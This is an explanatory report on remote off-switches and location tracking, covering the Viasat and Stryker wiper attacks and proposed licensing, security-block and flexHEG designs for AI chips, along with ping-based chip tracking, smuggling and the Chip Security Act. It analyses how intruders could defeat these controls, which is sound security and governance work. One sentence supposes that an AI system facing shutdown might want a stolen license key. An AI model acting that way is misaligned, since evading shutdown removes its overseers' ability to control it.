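On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network in Europe. The network's owner, the American company Viasat, had recently bought the business from the satellite operator Eutelsat. A Eutelsat subsidiary, Skylogic, still ran the affected part for Viasat under a transition agreement.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker entered through a VPN device, meant to let authorized staff connect from outside, and moved into the part of the network that operators used to manage customers' equipment. The attacker then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

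The attacker's route through the VPN device is fairly well established. Aerospace America compared Viasat's account with a study by a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and a security researcher's examination of one of the modems, and all three agree on it. The security firm SentinelOne identified AcidRain, a program that erases the memory of modems and routers, and Viasat confirmed that the attacker had used it. This is consistent with Viasat's account, because an operator who can send commands to a modem can order it to run a program. Saunders said in the conference talk *Defending KA-SAT* that Viasat later reverse-engineered the attacker's tools to check that they would cause the damage it had found in the modems' memory.

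The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Operators lost remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, according to the encyclopedia article *Viasat hack*. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom blamed Russia that May. If they are right, an attack aimed at Ukraine also hit customers in countries that were not at war.

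The attack affected only one consumer part of the network, and most KA-SAT users kept their service. Viasat said the modems were not permanently unusable, but by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements and was still supplying more. It was also still fending off further attempts to disrupt the service, according to a Reuters report cited by Steinbrecher in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

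Operators need management systems like Viasat's to configure and repair equipment they can't visit. Viasat's system was not designed as an off-switch, as the dealership's device was, but anyone who can remotely rewrite a device's memory can also stop it from working. Repair then takes far longer than the attack, because a modem that can't connect to the network can't receive a fix through it.

### Stryker's laptops and phones

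On 11 March 2026 an attacker wiped tens of thousands of devices belonging to Stryker, an American maker of hospital equipment. Stryker managed its employees' laptops and phones through Intune, a Microsoft service. Intune lets administrators erase a device remotely, which is useful when an employee loses a laptop containing confidential files.

A week later, CISA (2026) warned American organizations about attackers who misuse legitimate device-management software, citing the attack on Stryker. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* reports that the hackers used Intune's wipe function. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive also describes the attack as an abuse of Stryker's Intune system.

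The best figure for the damage comes from Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, who refers to "40,000 laptops wiped" in Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He says the attack also affected people's phones, but not how many. The attackers claimed to have hit more than 200,000 servers, computers and other devices, and The Record gives the same number for the devices wiped. The security company SOCRadar cites a news report in which an unnamed source put the total at nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. The 80,000 figure could be compatible with Lobo's if it includes phones, but Stryker has not confirmed either that figure or the attackers'.

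How the attacker gained control of Intune is less certain. According to reports summarized by SOCRadar, the attacker took over one administrator's account and used it to create another with the highest level of access, but Stryker has not publicly confirmed this. The company at first said it had found no malicious software, but Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) later reported that investigators had found a file the attacker used to run commands and hide activity. Stryker said the file could not spread to other computers.

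Lobo said Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks, and its factories were fully operational again in the week of 1 April. The company also lost its electronic ordering system for a time. Its sales grew by 2.4 percent in the quarter, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, compared with its full-year forecast of 8 to 9.5 percent. It kept that forecast because it expected to make most of the delayed sales later in the year.

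Some employees may have lost personal data as well as work files. *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, collects unconfirmed posts by people who said they worked at Stryker. One of them, apparently in Australia, reported losing all the personal data on private devices enrolled in the company's system. The same person reported being unable to log in to many accounts because their phone supplied the login codes. If this report is accurate, the attack also erased some of what employees needed for the recovery.

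The attack also disrupted patient care, although Stryker said its medical products were unaffected and safe to use. Hospitals had to reschedule some operations because deliveries of custom-made implants were late. Federal prosecutors said the disruption had in some cases interfered with emergency care in Maryland, where clinicians were told to fall back on radio consultation and verbal descriptions. Some hospitals also disconnected from Stryker's systems because they feared the attack would spread.

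A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility and called the attack retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies. According to the Justice Department, Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the website where the claim appeared.

The Stryker attacker exploited an administrator's ability to act on a huge number of distant machines within hours, the same feature that makes a remote-disable command attractive to a regulator. The case differs from a government or manufacturer holding power over somebody else's equipment, because Stryker was managing devices for its own business.

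CISA advised companies to require a second administrator's approval before anyone wipes devices. In Texas, such a rule might have stopped an intruder with one borrowed password. At Stryker, it would have helped only if the attacker could not also create or take over a second administrator account.

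## How an AI chip could be switched off from a distance

Off-switches for AI chips are still proposals. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI through its hardware and listed chip off-switches among those that seem technically possible but have no working prototype. But some designers have published enough detail to work out what an intruder could do with each kind of off-switch.

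### What the designers want

One aim of an off-switch is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them in another country and send them on. James Petrie, who has published two of the most detailed designs, argues in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that smuggled chips would be useless if they soon stopped working. He thinks chip makers might cooperate if the mechanism let them sell to customers the controls now exclude.

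Other proponents want a way to halt dangerous AI projects. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of laws, chip tracking and technical controls that would stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. They admit that computation is only an indirect sign of danger, though it is easier to measure than the danger itself. Regulators would have to keep revising the limit, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

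In Petrie's example of an emergency, a leading AI company discovers that a common training method produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Regulators could then withhold permission from many chips at once while they work out a response.

### A stop command or an expiring license

A chip with a remote-disable command runs until it receives a signed stop message, much like the cars in Texas. A chip with offline licensing runs only while it holds an unexpired signed license, so it eventually stops if nobody sends a new one.

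A stop message only works if it reaches the chip, and a smuggler can keep chips off the internet in a room that blocks radio signals. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown locations. Under licensing, the smuggler has to get a license from the regulator to run the chips, and the regulator can refuse without knowing where they are.

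The chip never has to contact the regulator. Its owner can request a license by email or through a website and carry the license into a data center with no internet connection. Petrie thinks most owners would prefer this to giving a regulator remote access to their chips.

Licensing is slower than a shutdown command, which could stop a connected chip almost immediately. A licensed chip can keep running until its license expires, and owners might stockpile licenses in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand proof, through attestation, that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more.

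A shutdown command may therefore suit a known, connected data center. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention hardware for remotely shutting down a large cluster of chips if it exceeded a limit. But published designs mostly rely on licenses, even when they use other names for them. Ansari's "remote disablement" category, for example, consists largely of chips that stop or slow down unless someone renews their license.

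### A license checked by firmware

Petrie's 2024 design adds licensing to existing chips through a firmware update. A license is a small file that the regulator signs. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a license in memory and checks that:

- the device number in the license matches the chip's own;
- the license number is higher than any the chip has used before;
- the allowance is plausible, and not negative, for example;
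- the signature matches the regulator's public number, which is stored in the firmware.

If the license passes, the chip records the license's number and adds the allowance to a usage meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license.

The meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 of them. At an assumed speed of 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it would last:

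10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and regulators can treat them as a rough measure of running time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists alternatives, including energy use and data moved to and from memory. Comparing several of these measures would make tampering harder to hide. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organization RAND in which a chip with an expired license would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance.

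Intel already sells a similar service, called On Demand, which requires customers to buy a license before they can use certain functions of a processor. This shows that licensing can work commercially, but a government or smuggler with thousands of AI chips would have much stronger reasons to defeat it than Intel's customers do.

Recording the used licenses is hard. Petrie prefers to use eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, but he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Suppose it has 100 and blows one for each license. If each license lasted 6.8 days, the chip would run out of fuses after about 680 days. To last five years, each license would have to cover at least 18 days, which would make the off-switch slower. Restarting the chip uses up the fuses sooner, because any unused part of the current license is lost.

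In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a first version in three months and a sturdier one in six. Nvidia's public documents suggested that its H100 chip already had the most important security features. But owners of existing chips would have to install the update. Governments could require this or make it a condition of buying more chips, though neither would do much to stop smugglers who don't plan to buy openly. Petrie also accepts that someone with the right equipment could physically tamper with a chip, but hopes this would be too difficult to repeat on thousands of them.

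### Thousands of locks in one chip

His 2025 design is meant to make physical tampering much harder. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across a new chip and gives each one a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data. Each block works only while it has an allowance, and if a block stops, the chip produces faulty results. An attacker would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

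Each block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip is switched on. To get permission, the block generates a random 128-bit number, called a challenge. The owner sends the challenge to the regulator, which signs it and returns the signature as a license. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls with each operation.

Each license works for only one challenge, which is a random number, so an old license is useless unless the same number comes up again. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and every block received two licenses a day for five years, they would use about 3.7 trillion of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible challenges. The chance that a new challenge would match any of those is roughly 1 in 10^26.

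The blocks take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows about four transistors for each, which he rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is:

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Ansari suspects that each block will need more than 40,000 transistors once designers add protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or deliberately cause errors. Even if each block had to be ten times larger, 10,000 of them would take up only 5 percent of the chip, and 1,000 would take up 0.5 percent.

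The practical problems may matter more. Each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of challenges, and the owner of a disconnected data center might worry that the same channel could leak secrets. A flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Every restart sets the allowances to zero, so a data center that lost both power and its link to the regulator could not restart any of its chips.

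### FlexHEG: rules that several states could set

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which can see all data entering or leaving the chip. If somebody tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. The designers keep this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

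The guarantee processor can certify facts about how a company uses the chip. For example, it could confirm that the company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model. It can also enforce rules, such as requiring a license for very large computations. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or, at the other extreme, to a quorum of states.

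New rules and security fixes would arrive as firmware updates. The designers suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip if it goes too long without an update, perhaps three months. The chip would in effect have an expiring license, even if none of the rules mentions one. With a three-month limit, an owner who distrusts an update could delay it for at most three months before the chip is blocked. If every member of the quorum must sign each update, one state could stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

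The designers acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". They argue that one state would find it hard to misuse the rules if several major states had to approve them, and that a device that only certifies facts gives governments no new power to coerce anyone. The second argument holds only if a later update could not add enforcement.

FlexHEG's guarantee processor also can't detect what people do with the results of a computation. If an AI model searches a program for security flaws, the chip's activity looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The designers expect that a strong enough protective case and reliable ways to certify facts could take several years to develop.

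Ansari rates both flexHEG and the security blocks as needing research and development, the third of four levels that run from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings come from published studies, not new tests. A single case is easier to fortify than thousands of exposed blocks, but breaking into it could defeat the whole system. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of hardware, and that it would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. By then, chip manufacturing may be spread across more companies, which would make the hardware harder to impose.

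Ansari rates remote disablement as needing technical research and development, and as politically speculative because countries that import chips would object to giving the exporting countries power over their computers. Sharing control among governments might reduce that objection. But Ansari also considers it speculative to require several parties to sign before a large training run can start, partly because nobody has settled what happens if one fails to respond.

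### What an intruder would gain

The two kinds of off-switch fail in nearly opposite ways:

| Event | Remote-disable command | Offline licensing |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can stop chips | The thief can keep chips running |
| Somebody destroys every copy of the key | Chips keep running, and nobody can stop them | Chips stop when their licenses run out |
| An attack or fault blocks the regulator's service | Chips keep running until the service returns | Chips stop if the service does not return in time |

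Someone who stole the command key could stop every connected chip that accepts it. The victims would mostly be owners who follow the rules, because smuggled chips in a shielded room would never receive the command. The damage would depend on whether the command only paused the chips or left them beyond remote repair, as happened with Viasat's modems.

Someone who stole the key used to issue licenses could issue unlimited licenses. They could also stop other people's chips if the design lets a license cancel or restrict earlier ones, but not if a license can only add to a chip's allowance.

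This theft would defeat the purpose of the off-switch, and the regulator might not notice it, because chips check their licenses without contacting the regulator. A smuggler or a government under export controls would want such a key, and an AI system that people were trying to shut down might want one too. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several regulators to sign each license.

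If the keys were destroyed in the 2025 design, the loss would be permanent, because the blocks accept only signatures that match a public number built into their circuits. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but every backup is another copy that somebody could steal. The 2024 design would be easier to recover, since the chip maker could send out firmware with a new public number.

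An attacker could also shut down chips without the keys, by cutting off the service that issues their licenses. If each chip held a single 6.8-day license and renewal times were spread evenly, half the chips would stop within 3.4 days. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days and emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or even physical storage devices. Longer licenses would give honest owners more time to survive an outage, but they would also make regulators wait longer to stop a dangerous project.

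The chip maker's firmware signing key may be the most valuable key for an intruder to steal. In the 2024 design, the firmware contains both the license check and the regulator's public number. Someone who could sign new firmware and get chips to install it could therefore remove the check, put a different regulator in charge or make the chips reject every license. The intruder might not have to steal the key. Petrie notes that an employee could add a hidden flaw before the company signs the firmware, and Juniper unknowingly distributed altered software in much the same way.

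The 2025 design limits this danger because the blocks check licenses in their own circuits. New firmware could not forge permission, but it might still stop the chip by failing to pass licenses on to the blocks. FlexHEG is more exposed because its updates can change the rules, and chips may have to install those updates to keep working. But any signed firmware carries some of this risk, even on a chip without an off-switch.

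A regulator with lawful access could put pressure on a company without stealing anything, simply by failing to renew its licenses. A missing license might look like a delay, whereas a stop command would leave a signed message that investigators could examine. Petrie mostly leaves open who should make these decisions, but he argues that chip makers should not, because they might approve a questionable customer to avoid bad publicity.

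### When the signature scheme is fixed in silicon

An intruder who could calculate a signing key would not have to steal it. Petrie's main 2025 design uses ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based, like Juniper's random number generator, on elliptic curves. The design builds both the public number and the checking method into the chip's circuits, so no one can replace them, and the maker can't repair them.

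On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not say which systems were affected, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA separately told operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It also told them to look for certain older methods, including ECDSA with any curve except the large P-384 and P-521.

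Experts disagree about what this means for smaller curves such as P-256, which many websites use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA recommended P-384 before these discoveries and might have published the same list without them.

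Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the makers of Chrome and Firefox are also moving away from P-256. That makes Valsorda's reading more plausible, but it doesn't show what an attack would cost. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) also infers that some curves are no longer strong enough. It adds that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA, an older method, suggests that AI has not found a better way to break it.

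An attack that is too expensive to be a widespread threat could still be worth using against a chip regulator. Few criminals would spend millions of dollars to impersonate one small website, but a government might spend that much on a key that works on the off-switches of a million AI chips.

Another reason to prefer licensing is that it would limit the damage if somebody broke the scheme. The attacker could issue licenses and run any chip that accepted them, which would make the control useless, but honest owners could keep working. If the chips instead had a remote-disable command fixed in their circuits, the attacker could stop the connected chips, and no software update could make them ignore the forged commands.

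Adding a stronger scheme is not enough if the chip still accepts the old one. Hurst makes this point about website certificates, where an attacker who can forge the old kind can deceive any computer that still accepts it, even if that computer also accepts the replacement. A firmware update can remove the old scheme, as long as the chip's method of checking firmware is still secure. But some devices have that method built into the hardware, and Hurst advises buyers to ask whether changing it would mean replacing the circuit board.

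Security hardware often lags behind current cryptography. Trusted Platform Modules, for example, are small chips that protect a computer's keys. Garrett says that most of those more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA with relatively short keys. Owners can't upgrade these chips as easily as software.

In case a signature scheme fails, Petrie recommends using different schemes for different blocks on the same chip, including some that resist quantum computers. An attacker who broke one scheme would then control only some of the blocks, and the chip would still not work properly. But the owner would need valid licenses for every kind of block, so losing the key for one kind could stop the chip.

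Petrie also suggests blocks that use no cryptography. Each block would store 10,000 secret random bits, the regulator would keep a copy, and a license would have to contain 50 of those bits, which the block had selected at random. No mathematical discovery could break this scheme, but the regulator would have to guard all the secrets. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, they would take up 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes. A thief who copied that database could issue licenses for all the chips. Critics of Clipper's escrowed keys worried about a similar danger.

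Designers could instead use post-quantum signatures from the start. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing recent AI research. However, Petrie based his estimate of 40,000 transistors per block on elliptic curves, so it may not apply to post-quantum schemes. According to Matishak and Martin, a US executive order signed in June 2026 requires the most important systems it covers to adopt post-quantum signatures by 2031. An off-switch chip that a company began designing now might not reach customers until 2030, and they would probably still be using it well after that deadline.

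## How an AI chip's location could be tracked

An off-switch is meant to make a smuggled chip useless, while location verification only helps investigators discover the smuggling. Nvidia's tracking software, a simple version of this, already covers more than 100,000 chips. Location verification gives a hijacker less direct power than an off-switch, but it produces records of where the world's AI computing power is, and people may act on records that are wrong.

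### How many chips are missing

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

The true number could be very different. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum, and researchers have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, compares the problem to an iceberg because nobody knows whether 50 or 90 percent of the smuggling is hidden. The total would be twice what investigators have found in the first case and ten times as much in the second.

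Even Nvidia no longer disputes that chip smuggling happens. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

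A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Erich Grunewald, who studies the trade, told Transformer that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also found Chinese universities among the likely routes.

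The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, can inspect foreign data centers but has a small budget and little idea where to send inspectors. Tim Fist, a former engineer now at a Washington think tank, says in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that tracking would at least show which chips are very likely still in place and which are worth investigating.

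Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly filled a site with non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

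### Timing a chip's reply

The leading proposal is ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares it with GPS. GPS can locate a device to within 3 to 100 meters, but it is easy to fake with about $200 of equipment and may not work inside a data center. Ping timing has an error of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, but it is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

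A check has four steps:

1. A "landmark server" at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its attestation key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the measured time covers the journey in both directions. So for a round trip of one millisecond:

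maximum distance = (1 ÷ 2) × 200 = 100 km

If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be there or across the border in Malaysia, but not in China. It is probably much closer than 100 kilometers, because cables rarely run in a straight line and signing the reply takes time. A radio signal travels through air about one and a half times as fast as a signal travels through fiber, so a cautious regulator might allow for 150 kilometers.

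If the reply takes 30 milliseconds instead, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, a range that includes parts of southern China. The chip may have been smuggled there, or it may be next door to the server with a slow connection. Response times can therefore prove that a chip is near the server, but not that it is far away. Regulators would need servers close to the data centers they want to check, and could combine the limits from several servers to narrow down a chip's location.

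Tracking chips this way would be cheap by chip industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips.

### What the delay can't prove

A smuggler could put another computer in the registered data center to answer for the chip. If the real chip is in Shenzhen, the computer has to forward the random number there and wait for the signature, which makes the reply too slow. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's key, the computer can sign the number without contacting the chip, and the check will pass.

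Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access and specialized laboratory equipment might be able to extract a chip's key, because Nvidia did not design its key storage to resist such attacks. Each chip has its own key, so hiding a shipment of 10,000 chips this way would take 10,000 extractions.

One proposal is to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In a test, parts of a chip raced to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeeded served as a fingerprint. The method identified 24 Nvidia chips with 98.8 percent accuracy from one measurement and 100 percent from the better of two. Nobody knows yet whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or heat up, or whether they remain distinct among millions of chips.

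Timing is also a problem for fingerprints. Each fingerprint measurement took about 2.9 seconds. An owner who could run it 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip up to 2,900 kilometers without changing the total response time.

Smugglers might also exploit how a regulator converts time into distance. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than the physical limit because of detours and congestion. If the regulator uses typical internet speeds to estimate a chip's distance, someone with a private fiber line can make a distant chip look closer. The regulator can prevent this by assuming that signals travel at the physical limit, but then more chips that really are outside China will fail to prove it.

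The chip also has to be switched on and connected. It can't respond while it is in a crate, which is when much of the smuggling happens, so the first sign of a theft may be that a chip never reports from its destination. Chips also stop responding for reasons other than theft. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million chips would need replacing each year, and investigators would have to tell these apart from stolen ones.

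Even a perfect location check does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which would pass the check whether it was serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, published a study called *Tracking AI Chips*. They compared five categories of method:

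- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends a chip to be checked;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification.

Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

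The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods. Ping-based verification detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This is a strong result, but it depends more on the assumptions behind the scenarios than on their number. If smugglers found a cheap way to extract keys, for example, detection rates could fall far outside the simulated range.

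CSET does not recommend relying on ping-based verification alone. It concludes that the most effective system would probably add a small number of physical inspections, which would be especially useful for following up on suspicious results.

Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about mail-in inspections and rate random return requests as highly effective. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or other authorized office, which is too little time to bring them back from China. But they acknowledge that an owner might send a replica or move a serial number to another chip, and CSET might have considered the method insecure for that reason. Embassy staff could reduce the risk by switching the chip on and having it sign a message.

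### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and House members of both parties introduced a companion bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Avellar and Grunewald report that the vote was unanimous.

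*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which allows mechanisms based on software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical measures such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department decides which measures qualify. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that audits would let companies keep some data centers disconnected from the internet.

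The committee's version sets these deadlines:

- Within one year of the bill becoming law, Commerce must require every covered chip that is exported, or moved within or between foreign countries, to have a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. The 2025 version allowed 180 days.
- Within the same year, Commerce must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering.
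- Within two years, Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms. It then has up to two more years in which it may require them, so they might not arrive until four years after the bill becomes law.

An amendment dated June 2026 and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) keeps the one-year deadline for the first requirement.

Rehman, who stresses having no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable, which would give owners time to move incriminating equipment. Commerce could still order surprise visits, but the word doesn't require them.

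The bill's supporters deny that it would create an off-switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause prevents officials from using the Act to demand an off-switch, but it doesn't stop a company from installing one or Congress from requiring one later. The group therefore overstates the clause's effect when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms.

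The clause comes from the 2025 version of the bill. Congress has since rewritten other parts, so the clause may not reach the final law in the same form. It would matter most for the stronger mechanisms that Commerce may require later, because without the clause those mechanisms could include an off-switch.

The bill's best chance of becoming law in 2026 is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to it, and Beijing denounced the chip restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but negotiators still had to agree on a final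 text.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his first public support to a group of chip measures for the defense bill. Politico called the endorsement significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not settled the final text.

### Fleet Intelligence and the argument over feasibility

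In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tracking tool that customers could use to monitor their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses communication delays and technical data that servers send back to assess whether chips are in authorized places.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. These newer cloud companies, which rent out AI chips, will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

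The requirement is a real change, but it leaves large gaps. It doesn't cover universities or companies that buy chips for their own use, and a shell company that plans to disappear has no reason to install the software. Huang (2026) conceded in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate committee, that no company could stop smuggling alone.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes Foster describing their reaction as "yeah,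 of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's later announcement makes Foster's account more believable. A company that can locate 100,000 chips for willing customers has probably solved most of the ordinary engineering problems. It is less clear whether the tool can catch an owner who tries to cheat, and Nvidia would not elaborate when Reuters asked whether its technology could prevent smuggling. So the Semiconductor Industry Association could be right that the technology is untested against determined smugglers, even if it is wrong about feasibility.

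A tracking system can be useful even if it misses some smugglers. Evading it by extracting keys or renting private fiber lines costs money, and each failed check gives investigators a new lead.

Some foreign customers may worry more that tracking could become part of an off-switch, as it would under two proposals. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators might one day use "region locking", which disables or slows a chip that can't prove its location.

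### What a hijacker could do with tracking

IAPS notes that regulators could use location data to find large clusters of chips that might be training AI models, and to roughly estimate a model's size. Someone who broke into the tracking system could do the same. Large data centers are already hard to hide, so the data would reveal most about smaller or deliberately discreet sites, and about who owns the chips inside them.

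Smugglers might care more about which chips have failed their checks. Like a stolen list of wiretap targets, this would reveal which of their operations investigators had noticed, so they could abandon those routes and keep using the others.

A hijacker could also create false alarms, possibly without breaking into the tracking system. Suppose a rival's data center near Singapore normally replies in one millisecond. Someone who controls a router on the path could delay each reply by 30 milliseconds. The regulator's limit would then rise from 100 to 3,100 kilometers, and the replies would no longer prove that the chips were outside China.

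The Chip Security Act would require a report to BIS but would first allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. An inspection would clear the owner, but in the meantime they might lose customers or have trouble buying more chips. The damage would be much greater under region locking, because the chips could slow down or stop. A smuggler might also set off thousands of false alarms to make investigators overlook a real one.

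A false pass on the location test would be harder to notice, because nothing would stop working and the regulator would see only that the chip had passed. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who controls a landmark server can falsify its time measurements. The server could report that a reply from China took one millisecond, even though the chip's signature was genuine. Requiring several separately controlled servers to agree would make this more difficult.

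If regulators compare the measurements with a list of approved locations, the intruder might not have to tamper with the servers. Changing one address on the list could make a smuggled chip look legitimate or a legitimate chip look stolen.

### Company records or a central registry

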